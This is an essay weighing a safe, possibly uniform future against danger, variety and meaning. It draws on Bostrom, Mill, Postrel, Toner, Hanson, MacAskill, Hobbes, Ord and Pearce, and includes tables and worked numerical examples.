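The first item on Bostrom's list of what would survive is pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly because they picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress. The second is what he calls experience texture, which means that people take their pleasure in something, such as beauty, truth or goodness. The third is artificial purpose, Suits's idea that people can set themselves a goal and make using only limited means part of it. Other people and traditions can also give them purposes they haven't just made up. Finally, Bostrom thinks there are many "quiet" values, such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape, which we barely notice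 now because urgent problems take up our attention.

Interestingness is harder to sustain, since someone who lived for a billion years might run out of interesting things. Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Deep Utopia* reports that Bostrom isn't sure whether possible art would run out, but suggests that people could learn to care about finer and finer distinctions. Other pleasures hardly depend on novelty. In Bostrom's example, the 162,330th cup of tea of your life, drunk on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one you drank a century earlier. Yudkowsky treats a supply of novelty as necessary for a good life, while Bostrom seems willing to let it run low if enough else is good.

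### A machine that could carry you up

To see what these shortcuts would take away, imagine a woman in a post-instrumental world who is thinking of climbing Everest. She might have many reasons to go.

| What she wants | What a machine could do | Does she still have to climb? |
|---|---|---|
| The view from the top | Carry her there | No |
| Strong legs and lungs | Condition her body overnight | No |
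| Skill with ropes and ice | Edit it into her brain | No |
| The feeling of triumph | Produce it directly | No |
| To bring down a stranded stranger | Do it faster and more safely | No |
| To have climbed the mountain by her own effort | Nothing | Yes |
| To please a friend who wants her to climb it herself | Nothing | Yes |
| To risk her life | Stay away | Yes |

A machine can't replace a climber when she or somebody else wants her to do the climbing herself. Alexander points out that helicopters can already take people up mountains without spoiling the climb for those who go on foot.

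A climber would find rescue harder to refuse than a ride to the top. She has to turn down the ride only once, when she is warm and rested at the bottom. But if a machine could take her home at any moment, she would have to turn it down every time she was frozen, exhausted or terrified. Yudkowsky's observation about shortcuts is most convincing here. A climber who can always leave may still need great determination, but she has less reason to be afraid.

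She could avoid this by climbing where no machine will come to help her. Alexander was most impressed by a few passing references in Bostrom's book to places outside utopia's reach, where anyone who dies stays dead. He asks what should happen if a climber there falls into a crevasse and shouts that she has changed her mind. A safe word would give her the shortcut again, but without one, someone has to let her die while she begs for help.

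A compromise would be for the machine to come only when she would otherwise die or suffer permanent injury, like the climber's hidden net. She could still fail and be cold, hurt and frightened, as in Yudkowsky's world where people get blisters but never need wheelchairs.

If she did choose to climb without any rescue, the stakes would be completely real. Her partner on the rope could die if she were careless, so she would have the kind of responsibility that Swinburne thought required the power to do serious harm. The partner would also have agreed to the risk, unlike most victims of disease and poverty. Chosen obstacles can therefore supply effort, fear, courage and even responsibility, but not the chance to save people from trouble that nobody chose. Hurka said utopia would lack that good, but a climber who misses it is in effect wishing that somebody were in trouble.

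### Robots at the wedding

Bostrom thinks we can still be useful to one another. Suppose Ben wants Anna to climb a mountain herself, and Anna cares about Ben's wishes. Anna then has a real purpose, because no machine can do it for her. Alexander finds this gimmicky when people take it to extremes, such as vowing to be miserable unless a friend climbs Everest, just to give the friend a way of making a difference.

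The vow is gimmicky because its only point is to create a purpose. Most of what people want from each other isn't invented for that reason. A girl who wants her father to come to the school play would not accept a robot in his place, even if it were a more enthusiastic audience. In the Clearer Thinking interview, the host, Spencer Greenberg, gives the example of a wedding speech. A machine might write a better one, but the couple would be disappointed that their friend had put no thought into it. Bostrom makes the same point about traditions, since we would not be keeping up a ritual if robots performed it for us.

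These purposes will last only as long as people prefer other people to machines. If the girl would rather have the robot in the audience, her father has lost one of his purposes. Bostrom expects some artificial companions to become very good company, and he wonders whether many of us dislike that prospect only because of when we grew up.

Full knowledge could also spoil some activities. Alexander imagines that scientists understand genes and training so well that a computer can predict exactly how much anyone can lift. Weightlifting then becomes a contest in following a schedule, and someone loses the gold medal because he skipped a session for his mother's funeral. Team games would be less affected, because a computer that gave the Red Sox a 78.6% chance of winning would be much like a good betting model today. Religion might suffer more. Alexander says going to church would be like doing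 taxes if people knew for certain which religion was true.

Even if many purposes survive, they may not make a life meaningful. According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that life in his utopia would fall short on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning, which requires people to produce something of value in the world. Bostrom offers his own theory, on which loving and appreciating what is good can be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never defends this theory against its rivals. Bostrom also suggests that wonderful experiences might make up for any missing meaning, but doesn't say how to weigh one against the other. This is a serious gap, because readers want to know whether the exchange is worthwhile.

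Agatonović (2025) objects that Bostrom overlooks how closely meaning and value in human life are tied to work. The strength of this objection depends on why work matters. If it matters because it involves skill and effort, a utopian who builds her own house has both. If it matters because other people depend on the result, Agatonović has identified the same loss as Hurka, and hobbies won't make up for it.

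### Wanting something else

People might also stop minding what a safe world lacks. Ginevra Davis, who wrote the Arena Magazine review, calls it a fantasy to imagine humans ruling a solved universe with the desires they evolved on the African savanna. She says they would change, and would want to. The economist Robin Hanson similarly doubts that anyone in such a future would share Bostrom's values, which he considers typical of academics in rich Western countries. He notes that Bostrom has little to say about honour or about having countless descendants. If Davis and Hanson are right, we can't assume that people in a safe world would miss what we would.

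People in a safe world might even re-engineer themselves so that having nothing useful to do no longer hurts. Alexander thinks they could produce a feeling of deep meaning as easily as bliss, so the danger is that people in utopia might wrongly feel that their lives were full of meaning, not that they would feel empty. Yudkowsky accepts that people who live alongside far superior minds must either stop caring that they are unnecessary or keep those minds out of their affairs. But he advises changing the world before changing people, and making small changes to people before large ones.

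Some ways of changing people would clearly hide the problem. Suits's utopians solved theirs by coming to believe that somebody needed their houses, which was true only because they had banned the machines. Hurka considers Robert Nozick's experience machine, which can make people believe they are discovering a cure for cancer when they are discovering nothing. He thinks their lives lack something, however good they feel, because their minds no longer match the world.

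People can change what they want without believing anything false. A woman might know that nobody needs her help and gradually stop wishing that they did. Bostrom defends this kind of change by comparing it to the way our pupils widen at night to take in more light. He thinks that when there are no emergencies left, it is appropriate to care more about friendship, beauty and tradition.

If being unnecessary is bad only because it is painful, this change solves the problem completely. But if being useful is good whether or not we want to be useful, she still lacks that good and has lost the desire that would have made her notice. We can't tell which is true from her contentment, because a strong enough treatment would also make a prisoner content with his cell.

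It matters what the new desires are for. Hurka's principle that it is good to love good things supports a change that makes people enjoy music or one another's company more, but not one that makes them satisfied with whatever they have. Someone who had lived both with and without the wish to be useful would be better able to judge, but she could act on her judgment only if the change was reversible.

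## The case for leaving the future open to experiment

People can often judge a way of living only after they have tried it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that this is a reason to let them try. Human beings make mistakes, he wrote, and most of what they take for truth is only half true. He therefore wanted "different experiments of living" (now usually called experiments *in* living) as well as different opinions, so that people could find out in practice what each way of life was worth. He insisted that people experiment only at their own risk. In his example, a newspaper may print that corn-dealers starve the poor, but nobody may shout it to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house.

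Mill gives three reasons for not simply following custom. First, although he thinks we should take custom seriously as a record of what other people have learned, their experience may have been too narrow, or they may have drawn the wrong lesson from it. Second, even a sound custom may not suit a particular person. Mill compares lives to boots, which fit only if they are made to measure or chosen from a whole warehouse, and he doubts that lives are easier to fit. Third, someone who follows a custom merely because it is the custom makes no choice, and Mill thinks that judgment and feeling weaken without use, as muscles do. He imagines human-shaped machines that could build houses, grow corn and even say prayers, and thinks that replacing even the stunted people of his own day with them would be a considerable loss.

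Some of these reasons could stop applying in a safe, uniform world. The first depends on people not knowing how best to live, and the second on people being different from one another. A society that could design its children might decide to make them alike instead of offering more ways to live. The third reason would hold even if people were alike and knew how best to live, but it supports choosing for oneself more than it supports variety. If a million people each thought hard and chose the same life, they would have used their judgment as much as if they had chosen differently.

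The argument therefore has to rest mostly on our ignorance, and an example with invented numbers illustrates how strong it can be. Suppose everyone has a way of life worth 70 out of 100. Ten communities, each with 1% of the population, spend one generation trying ten new ways of life, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100. The new ways are worth 50 on average, so the trials lower the world average by 2 points for that generation. If everybody then adopts the best of the eleven, the expected value rises to about 91, a gain of 21 points for every later generation. In a civilisation that lasts for thousands of generations, even a small chance of such an improvement would justify the trials.

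The example assumes that people can tell which community did best, and that failures hurt only volunteers. The second assumption is more doubtful, because a community's experiments can also harm its children, who haven't volunteered. For example, a commune might raise its children without schools.

Mill also appealed to history. He thought Europe had progressed because its nations and classes were so unlike one another, while China had made its people alike and then stopped progressing for thousands of years. He was wrong about China, which invented printing and gunpowder during that period. Mill did recognize that a uniform society can still change, but people who all change together cannot compare the alternatives. In England, he wrote, everyone had to dress like everyone else, though the fashion might change twice a year.

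### Fishing rotas and shipping containers

Virginia Postrel, in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), borrows Mill's phrase and divides people by how they feel about a future that nobody controls. Supporters of dynamism want "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition", while supporters of stasis want a regulated, engineered one. She uses "dynamism" to mean evolution through variation, feedback and adaptation, so Mill's changing fashions would hardly qualify.

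Postrel, an American journalist, divides the supporters of stasis into reactionaries, who want stability, and technocrats, who want control. In a 1995 television debate, the anti-technology activist Jeremy Rifkin, seated with the left, and the conservative Pat Buchanan, seated with the right, were surprised to find that they agreed. But she argues that such alliances don't last, because each group wants a different single future and can win only if everyone else accepts it.

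Postrel does not oppose rules as such. *The Bonds of Life*, an article in *Reason* that she adapted from the book, lists five characteristics of rules that suit a dynamic society.

| Dynamist rules | One of Postrel's examples |
|---|---|
| Let individuals and groups act on their own knowledge | Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, spent over a decade working out a fair rota for fishing spots, which needed knowledge that no central official had |
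| Apply to simple, general units that people can combine in many ways | A shipping container fits trains, trucks and ships, whatever is inside it |
| Let people make clear, lasting commitments that others can enforce | Where contracts are hard to enforce, a salesman goes into business with a relative instead of the best button-maker |
| Protect criticism, competition and feedback | Toyota learned in 1970 that Volkswagen changed the dies on a press twice as fast, and eventually cut its own time to three minutes |
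| Provide a framework for competing sets of more specific rules | A fundamentalist university and a freewheeling one can both exist, and students choose between them |

The last rule leaves room for small pockets of uniformity. McDonald's can serve the same menu everywhere because its customers can eat somewhere else. Dynamist rules don't guarantee variety, since people could all freely choose the same university. A dynamist also wants to lock something in, because the general rules must hardly ever change. Postrel compares them to a building's foundations, which stay put while the owners rewire the rooms and move the furniture.

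Most of the failures in Postrel's examples did little lasting harm. A bad haircut grows out, and an unpopular paper towel disappears from the shops. Postrel asks whether we regard mistakes as permanent disasters or as correctable by-products of experiment, but the answer depends on the mistake, because nobody would be left to learn from an error that killed everyone.

### Control and catastrophe

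In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), Helen Toner, a former board member of OpenAI, argues that some policies favoured by people who work on AI safety are stasist. She thinks critics should make this complaint instead of wrongly accusing these people of hating technology or fearing all risk. Many of them, she says, assumed that having fewer leading AI projects, ideally only one, would be safer. Some want to keep dangerous technology in few hands, and in 2023 some briefly pushed for licences to train the most advanced models. She also dislikes the habit of asking for a "theory of victory", because a future that stays open has no final state to aim at. Her most extreme example is the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom considers as a defence against civilisation-destroying inventions.

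Toner still takes seriously the danger that catastrophic misuse of AI, or AI systems pursuing their own goals, could end dynamism permanently. She also spells out a condition that Postrel doesn't discuss directly, that people must be able to take part. She would not call an economy dynamic if AI systems ran it while people were dead or powerless, however inventive it was. Nor would she count it as success if governments prevented that outcome by concentrating power on a massive scale.

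She looks for measures that fit Postrel's rules. Transparency gives people information to act on, whistleblower protections help them criticise, and outside auditors make companies' promises more credible. She also values open models, but favours some caution before developers release the most advanced ones. She admits she doesn't have a full solution.

Anyone who wants an open future therefore has a strong reason to want safety as well. Toner's essay is less useful for cases where only central control would prevent a catastrophe. In those cases, a dynamist should care a lot about how long the control would last, because a regime that nobody can remove might prevent every later experiment, while a licensing scheme that expires after ten years prevents only some.

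### The container on the shelf

Isaac Asimov's novel *The End of Eternity* (1955) is about well-meaning controllers who never give up their power. In the plot summary given by Black Gate's *Eternity vs. Infinity*, an organisation called Eternity sends agents through time to alter history and increase human happiness, using the smallest change that will work. Andrew Harlan, one of its technicians, prevents a war by jamming a car's clutch. To reduce addiction in another era, he moves a container from one shelf to another on a spaceship, and a method of space travel vanishes from history.

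Harlan falls in love with a woman called Noÿs, who turns out to come from a distant future whose people want to destroy Eternity. She tells him that if Eternity survives, humanity will eventually leave Earth, meet other species, retreat, lose its sense of purpose and die out. Asimov has her conclude that by preventing disasters, Eternity "rules out the triumphs as well".

She makes the familiar claim that great achievements come from danger, and a more original one about how cautious people choose. According to *Time Control* (2010), anyone with the power to change history will use it to make things safer, however benevolent they are, and in the novel space flight dies out every time. An agent who prevents a war can count the lives saved but not the discoveries that the new history will never contain, and nobody living in it will miss them. A long series of changes could therefore lose a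 great deal even if each one looked like an improvement. The same bias can affect real decisions, such as whether to approve a drug. Regulators hear from the victims of a harmful drug they approved, but the patients whom a blocked drug would have saved seldom know that it existed.

A novel can't show how strong this bias is, since Asimov decided what would happen to space flight. The ending also fits awkwardly with the case for openness, because Noÿs's people compare possible histories and pick one for everyone, just as the Eternals did. And since Eternity leads to extinction, even a reader who cares only about humanity's survival should want it gone.

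### Cultures that no longer die

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that peace and comfort are already damaging our ability to correct mistakes, though nobody planned it. In *Our Big Oops*, he attributes humanity's success to the combination of people's ability to copy one another and natural selection among the resulting cultures. Selection keeps cultures working only if there is enough variety and selection pressure to keep up with changes in their surroundings and with the cultures' own drift. He compares this to driving, where a car stays on the road only if the driver can see and steer quickly enough for its speed and the bends ahead.

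Hanson says the conditions were good three hundred years ago, when the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures that were reluctant to change. War, famine and disease often tested these cultures, and when one went wrong, its neighbours soon replaced it.

On Hanson's account, nations then absorbed the peasant cultures, and a single worldwide elite culture came to dominate the nations. Health, wealth and peace weakened selection so much that cultures now hardly ever die. Meanwhile, the world economy doubles in under twenty years, and people admire activists who push for new norms that have little to do with helping a culture last. Hanson makes an exception for technology and business, where people can still easily try different methods. He worries about norms that individuals can hardly change alone, including those that affect how many children people have. He thinks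 these norms now drift with very little to correct them.

Hanson regards falling birth rates as the most plausible symptom. If present trends continue, he expects the world's population to shrink and innovation to stop. Insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), which double in size every twenty years, would then take over within a few centuries. At that rate, 300,000 people would become nearly ten billion in three hundred years. But this holds only if a group can grow more than 30,000-fold without changing its habits. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* suggests that liberal groups would split off from the Amish as they grew. Hanson himself expects the winners to become rich, peaceful and alike, and then to start drifting too.

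Innovation might also survive a fall in population. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a sympathetic critique based partly on an interview with Hanson, quotes Boyd, a scholar of cultural evolution, who argues that specialised institutions have made science and engineering less dependent on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. He accepts that cheap human-level AI could replace the missing innovators, but doubts that it will arrive in the fifty to a hundred years before innovation falters. His doubt looks out of date, since AI systems already do a growing share of research. But AI might not stop values from drifting, and the critique suggests that it could make the drift worse.

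### What selection rewards

Hanson calls a culture adaptive if it tends to last and spread, whether or not it is good. For example, a culture that had twice as many children as its neighbours because it kept girls out of school would be more adaptive than they were. Hanson connects being adaptive with being good by pointing out that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs their lineage to survive. That is true, but many people care more about how future people live than about whose descendants they are.

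*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replace liberal Western culture, selection has worked. Hanson answers in the comments that we value things about our culture that a very different one would discard, just as people who loved Roman culture had reason to resist its fall. This is a good reason to worry, but it comes from our values, not from evolution. A commenter gives a more general reason, that a culture with too little variety and selection will get worse at achieving *whatever* it values. That could happen, though selection preserves whatever helps a culture spread, which may have little to do with what its members want.

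Selection can also reward cruelty, because a brutal people may conquer a gentle one. Hanson admits that reviving war, poverty and disease would have "obviously severe costs", and that splitting the world into insular groups would be hard to enforce and bad for innovation. Milder remedies look weak. According to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, subsidising unusual communities would do little good, because their children would join the dominant culture unless the communities were very insular.

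But cultures may not have to die for people to correct their errors. Toyota learned from Volkswagen without either company going bankrupt, and norms can sometimes change in the same way. Chinese reformers largely ended foot-binding in the early twentieth century without another culture replacing theirs, partly by telling people that other nations didn't do it. Hanson (2024), in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, replies that reason is not the main cause of rapid changes in norms. He may be right about most changes, but a few important exceptions would show that the death of cultures is not the only remedy.

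The end of foot-binding supports Mill better than it supports Hanson. The reformers needed examples of other ways of life, but famine or conquest didn't have to eliminate the bad ones. In a world that had only ever had one culture, the reformers would have lacked some of their best evidence.

### Two ways for values to freeze

Hanson and MacAskill both want more experiments in politics and institutions, but they disagree about what threatens such experiments. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill warns that values could lock in within the next few centuries, largely because AI systems can be immortal and can copy themselves almost exactly. In his review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that MacAskill mixes up two processes: an immortal power with fixed values taking over the world, and competition gradually making the "fittest" values the most common without anyone taking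 over.

Hanson doubts that the first will happen. He says that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change, and that software rots even though it is also immortal. These examples show that immortality isn't enough, but MacAskill also relies on exact copying and the absence of rivals. Firms and cities can't be copied exactly, and they have rivals. Hanson adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years, but that would still leave a very long time under bad values.

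MacAskill worries about the second process as well, because a society can have more children or a faster-growing economy without being morally better. He would like humanity to have a "long reflection", perhaps lasting many centuries, in which it is safe from calamity and free to debate what a good life is. He also considers rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. He acknowledges the paradox that people would have to lock in some institutions and ideas to keep values in general from being locked in.

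Hanson thinks a central power that can limit competition between nations could also freeze their values, which is the outcome it was meant to prevent. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under competition. He suspects that many people favour regulation because they are sure of their own values and fear those values would lose, though he credits MacAskill with being less sure.

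The strength of Hanson's objection depends on what the central power would have to do. It would need an army to enforce a ban on conquest, but it could ignore how people lived. Limiting a country's population might require it to interfere in decisions about having children or moving abroad, which would give it far more control over the experiments it is supposed to protect.

### When the search is over

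If variety matters only because it helps us find the best way to live, it stops mattering once we have found it. In the example of the ten communities, everyone adopted the winning way of life after one generation, and the world became uniform because the experiment had succeeded. Mill called diversity a good only "until" people became much better at recognising all sides of the truth. MacAskill wants the long reflection to come before humanity makes irreversible choices, so presumably it too will end one day.

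Defenders of an open future can answer that the search never ends. Conditions change, people think of new ways to live, and a society that wrongly believed it had finished would have no dissenters to correct it. That is a good reason to keep some experiments going forever, but they could be small. If 1% of people tried new ways of life worth 50 on average, while the other 99% all lived the same way, with lives worth 91, the experiments would lower the world's average by only about 0.4 points. Anyone who wants a thousand flourishing cultures rather than a few test communities has to argue that people are too different for one way of life to suit them all, or that variety is good in itself.

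## The case that safety comes first

People who put safety first argue that variety, courage and freedom depend on it. Nobody can try out a new way of life, climb a mountain or speak a rare language after humanity has died out. This precondition argument doesn't require safety to be worth more than those other goods. It has a personal form, about what individuals need to live well, and a civilisational form, about what humanity needs to have a future.

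### The farmer who doesn't plant

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic statement of the personal form in *Leviathan* (1651). He asked how people would live with no government strong enough to protect them from one another. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by trickery or by joining with others, so everyone would have a reason to attack first. A farmer would have little reason to plant a crop, because he could expect strangers to take it and perhaps kill him. Hobbes concluded that there would be no farming, shipping, arts, letters or society. Worst of all, people would live in "continual fear, and danger of violent death".

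Fear does this damage even when nobody is fighting. Hobbes compares war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days, not a shower or two. A farmer who is too afraid of raiders to sow loses his harvest even if none come that year. To plant, he needs to be confident that he will be safe next year as well.

In Hobbes's state of war, force and fraud are the "two cardinal virtues", which is a problem for people who think danger improves character. A world with no security at all might be as bad for developing a moral character as the painless paradise that Hick thought would be the worst possible. The workman whom James admired on the iron building could be brave partly because he could trust that nobody would push him off and that he would be paid.

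But Hobbes exaggerated how much safety people need. He thought many native peoples of America lived in a state of war, but many of them farmed, traded over long distances and made treaties without the kind of ruler he had in mind. He also admitted that kings, who have no common ruler above them, point their weapons at one another like gladiators while their subjects go on working. Shakespeare wrote for London theatres that the authorities closed whenever plague got bad. Arts and letters need some security, but much less than a safe, uniform world would provide.

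### Why the last one per cent matters most

The argument is harder to reject when applied to civilisation, because extinction ends every human good at once. Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because the second also destroys everything later generations might have done.

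The same comparison applies to variety. If 99% of people died today, about 80 million would be left, and most of the world's languages might be gone. But their descendants could create new ones, as the people of Rome's former provinces turned Latin into French, Spanish and Romanian. Even a uniform world might become varied again in this way, whereas an extinct one could not. (Latin split up because its speakers lost touch with one another, so people who stayed in constant contact might need to make an effort.)

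In his 2013 paper on existential risk, Bostrom turned this reasoning into a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. To show how much is at stake, he supposes that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, which makes about $10^{16}$ lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. This result depends on counting people who don't exist yet. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the same cut in risk would save about 80 lives on average.

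Bostrom also argues that because we may not yet know which futures would be best, we should protect humanity's ability to find out and to steer towards them. In *The Precipice*, Ord similarly proposes that humanity reach existential security first, and then take its time deciding what to do with its future. On this view, people who disagree about the value of variety can postpone most of their argument until humanity is safe.

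### A tenth of one per cent

A risk that looks negligible in one century adds up over many. If the risk of catastrophe is $r$ in every century, the chance of surviving $n$ centuries is $(1-r)^n$. At 0.1% per century, the chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%.

| Risk in each century | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | Chance of surviving 1,000 centuries | Average time until catastrophe |
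|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 16% | Practically none | 600 years |
| 1% | 90% | 0.004% | 10,000 years |
| 0.1% | 99% | 37% | 100,000 years |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 90% | 1 million years |

The first row uses Ord's estimate of one in six for the total existential risk over the coming century. He attributes most of it to new technology, especially AI and engineered plagues. The last row uses his estimate for natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Both figures are his own judgments, and he doesn't expect the total risk to stay at one in six. If it did, humanity would probably not last another five hundred years.

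The arithmetic is also why people who put safety first want lasting security and not just a safe century. Suppose the risk is 0.1% per century forever, and an emergency measure removes it completely for the next hundred years. On average, civilisation lasts one century longer, because when the measure ends it faces the same prospects as before. Halving the risk permanently would add about 100,000 years. A large sacrifice for one safe century is therefore hard to justify by the length of the future, unless that century gives people time to make all the later ones safer too.

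### Pain nobody asked for

Existential security would leave most ordinary hardship in place. The argument for removing that hardship too starts from the claim that most of it is neither chosen nor good for people's character. Millions of children still die every year before they turn five, from dangers they didn't choose, and a child who dies can't grow in character from the experience. Some people who survived terrible experiences say they wouldn't undo them, but we never hear from those who didn't survive.

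It is often easier to admire suffering that someone else has to bear. According to Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering*, the nineteenth-century professor of obstetrics Charles Meigs called labour pains a "most desirable, salutary and conservative manifestation of the life force". In 1847, *The New York Journal of Medicine* reported a belief that pain was vital to surgery. Those doctors had grown up with pain that nobody could prevent, and some had found reasons to approve of it.

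The British philosopher David Pearce thinks the belief that emotional pain is necessary may one day sound quaint. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he argues that we should use genetic engineering and other technology to abolish suffering in all sentient life, including animals. As EA Forum's *David Pearce* explains, he wants to replace suffering with "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss". People would still feel better or worse as their circumstances changed, rather than all feeling the same constant ecstasy, but they would never feel bad.

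Suppose a woman's mood now ranges from −10 in despair to +10 in joy, and doctors shift the whole range so that it runs from +10 to +30. Good news still raises her mood as much as before. She can still prefer one composer to another, and her own children to other people's. Pearce stresses that his project to end pain suits people with very different values, so he is not arguing for a uniform world.

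Raal, in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, sums up Pearce's wider hopes as a civilisation of very long lives, great intelligence and great happiness, and asks who could argue with that. The psychologist Brock Bastian objects in *The Other Side of Happiness* (2018) that people who try to maximise pleasure and minimise pain rarely consider what would happen if they succeeded. One common worry is that we can't enjoy pleasure without something to compare it with. Pearce's gradients seem to answer this, because a mood of +28 still contrasts with a mood of +12.

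Pearce's gradients of pleasure may not keep people safe. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, because nothing makes them pull away from a hot pan. In Pearce's world, someone who touched the pan would feel her mood drop, but she would be moving from one pleasant state to another and might not let go quickly enough. We would need experiments to find out whether she would, and a reflex or an alarm might protect her instead.

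Grief raises a different problem. If the woman's son died and her mood fell from +25 to +10, she would still feel as good as we do at our happiest, and many people would doubt that she had loved him. Perhaps some sorrow is part of love, as some danger may be part of courage. That would be a reason to keep grief, but not cancer pain or clinical depression.

### Peace, plenty and discontent

The political theorist George Kateb defended peace and abundance against the critics of utopia in *Utopia and Its Enemies* (1963). Some critics object mainly to how people would reach utopia. The philosopher Karl Popper, for example, argued that attempts to rebuild a whole society according to a plan lead to violence and tyranny. Neumann and Kline's *Utopia and its Enemies by George Kateb* (1971) notes that Kateb rejects most of Popper's arguments, but also quotes Kateb as calling the practical difficulties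 of reaching utopia by violent revolution "overpowering". Someone can oppose any attempt to create utopia by force and still believe that it would be a good place to live.

Other critics wouldn't want to live in a utopia even if it were reached peacefully. According to the encyclopedia article *Utopias and Utopianism*, utopian writers aim at harmony within each person and between people. Their opponents reply that harmony leaves no room for wildness, excess, discontent, perversity, risk-taking or heroism, and so makes human nature poorer.

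This is a good objection to harmony, but peace and abundance require much less than harmony. People who have plenty to eat and no wars to fight can still quarrel about religion, leave their marriages and write angry poems. Poverty and war also suppress much variety. A girl who spends her days carrying water has little chance to find out whether she could have been a composer, a heretic or an explorer. According to the same article, the central idea of utopianism is that the real world, varied as it is, hasn't exhausted the possibilities of human nature. The critics' case would be much stronger if peace could last only among people who were easy to manage.

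### Bringing smallpox back

Some people may dislike the idea of a safe world just because it isn't the world they know. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, call an irrational preference for the existing state of things "status quo bias". One of their examples is a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers asked them all to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with a reliable supply, 60% preferred what they already had, as did 58% of those with the cheaper, less reliable service. Fewer than 6% of each group wanted the other group's service. Most people apparently preferred their own service because they were used to it.

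The reversal test is meant to expose this bias. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would make things worse overall, we ask whether reducing it would make things better. If they say that both changes would be bad, they need to explain why the present amount is best. Bostrom and Ord argue that a quantity that can vary widely will usually have only a few values from which a small change in either direction makes things worse, so it would be a coincidence if we were already at one of them.

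Bostrom and Ord mainly discuss human intelligence, but they also apply their reversal test to lifespan. In 2003, the US President's Council on Bioethics worried that much longer lives might be worth less, and added that it wouldn't want to shorten the present average lifespan either. Bostrom and Ord say the council needed to argue that both shorter and longer lives would be worse.

The same question applies to danger. Anyone who says the world would be worse with fewer deadly diseases, because people would have less occasion for courage and compassion, should also say whether it would be better with more. Few people would accept that it would. Health workers eradicated smallpox in the 1970s, and nobody proposes releasing the remaining laboratory samples to give people more occasion for courage.

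Bostrom and Ord discuss four ways to defend the status quo against the test. The first is that evolution has already found the best level. Human beings did evolve in danger, but evolution favours whatever helps people reproduce, which may not be what makes their lives go well. The second is that change is disruptive, though the disruption happens once and the benefits can last forever. The third is that the change could have terrible unforeseen effects, but it could also have wonderful ones. The fourth is that a greatly altered person might no longer be the same person, but protecting someone from malaria hardly alters them in that way.

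The comparison with smallpox is flawed because releasing the disease would be murder, which we might refuse to commit even if we thought the world had been better with smallpox in it. Bostrom and Ord's second version, the double reversal test, helps with this problem. In their example, poison gets into the water and causes mild brain damage, and people take a permanent treatment that raises their intelligence just enough to make up for it. Years later the poison disappears by itself. If nobody would add new poison to stop people becoming cleverer than they originally were, greater intelligence must have been worth having from the start.

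We can adapt this argument to danger. Imagine that a new fever starts killing 100,000 people a year, and doctors respond with a treatment for heart disease that saves just as many. Deaths are back to their old level. Then the fever begins to die out. We could restore the old death rate without killing anyone, by stopping the heart treatment. Hardly anyone would want to do that, so most people should agree that the treatment would have been an improvement even if the fever had never come.

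However, the test is weaker against large changes than against small ones, as Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote. The best level of danger is unlikely to be exactly today's, but it could easily lie somewhere between today's level and zero. A defender of struggle could support ending malaria and every war while wanting some avalanches to remain. Bostrom and Ord also imagine a series of poisonings, each followed by a treatment and a recovery, and ask where in the series people should have stopped. A critic could describe a similar series of fevers and ask the defender of avalanches which death was the last useful one, but the defender might answer that there is no sharp line.

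Clarke (2016) argues that the test's burden of proof can be met in another way, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord think. People might also resist the test because they are attached to what they already have. James's Americans would neither erase the Civil War nor start another, so they seem to fail the test. But they could reply that the war is part of their history and a new one would not be. Cohen's bias in favour of existing valuable things would support a similar reply.

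The test also applies to defenders of variety. The world has about 7,000 languages today. Someone who would regret having 3,500 but sees no point in having 14,000 needs to explain what is special about the present number. Baum and Owe pass the test because they tentatively favour more variety. A person who loves particular languages can answer that losing one destroys something she values, while the additional 7,000 have never existed. But someone who just finds the present mixture about right may have the same bias as the electricity customers.

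### When competition removes the fun

A dangerous future could also lack variety. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues that free competition could destroy much of what makes life varied and worth living. He imagines minds that run on computers and can be copied and edited. If such minds competed without regulation, those best at acquiring resources and copying themselves would come to dominate, and evolution could happen far faster than it does among animals.

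In one of his scenarios, minds only work and never have fun. Music, jokes, dancing and sport take time and energy, and they may have survived partly because they show other people how healthy or clever we are. A future mind might prove its abilities with less effort by letting others inspect it. Minds that still spent time on parties would then be at a disadvantage, and even a tiny one could matter. If two groups start out the same size, and one grows by 1% less in every generation because of the time and energy it spends on play, after 1,000 generations it will have only about one 23,000th of the other's numbers.

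In the other scenario, minds stop doing their own thinking and instead buy standard components for tasks such as arithmetic, planning and conversation, because these are cheaper and better than anything they could develop themselves. Eventually there might be no complete minds left, only components working for one another, and perhaps none of these would be conscious. There could be advanced technology and economic growth, but nobody to enjoy them.

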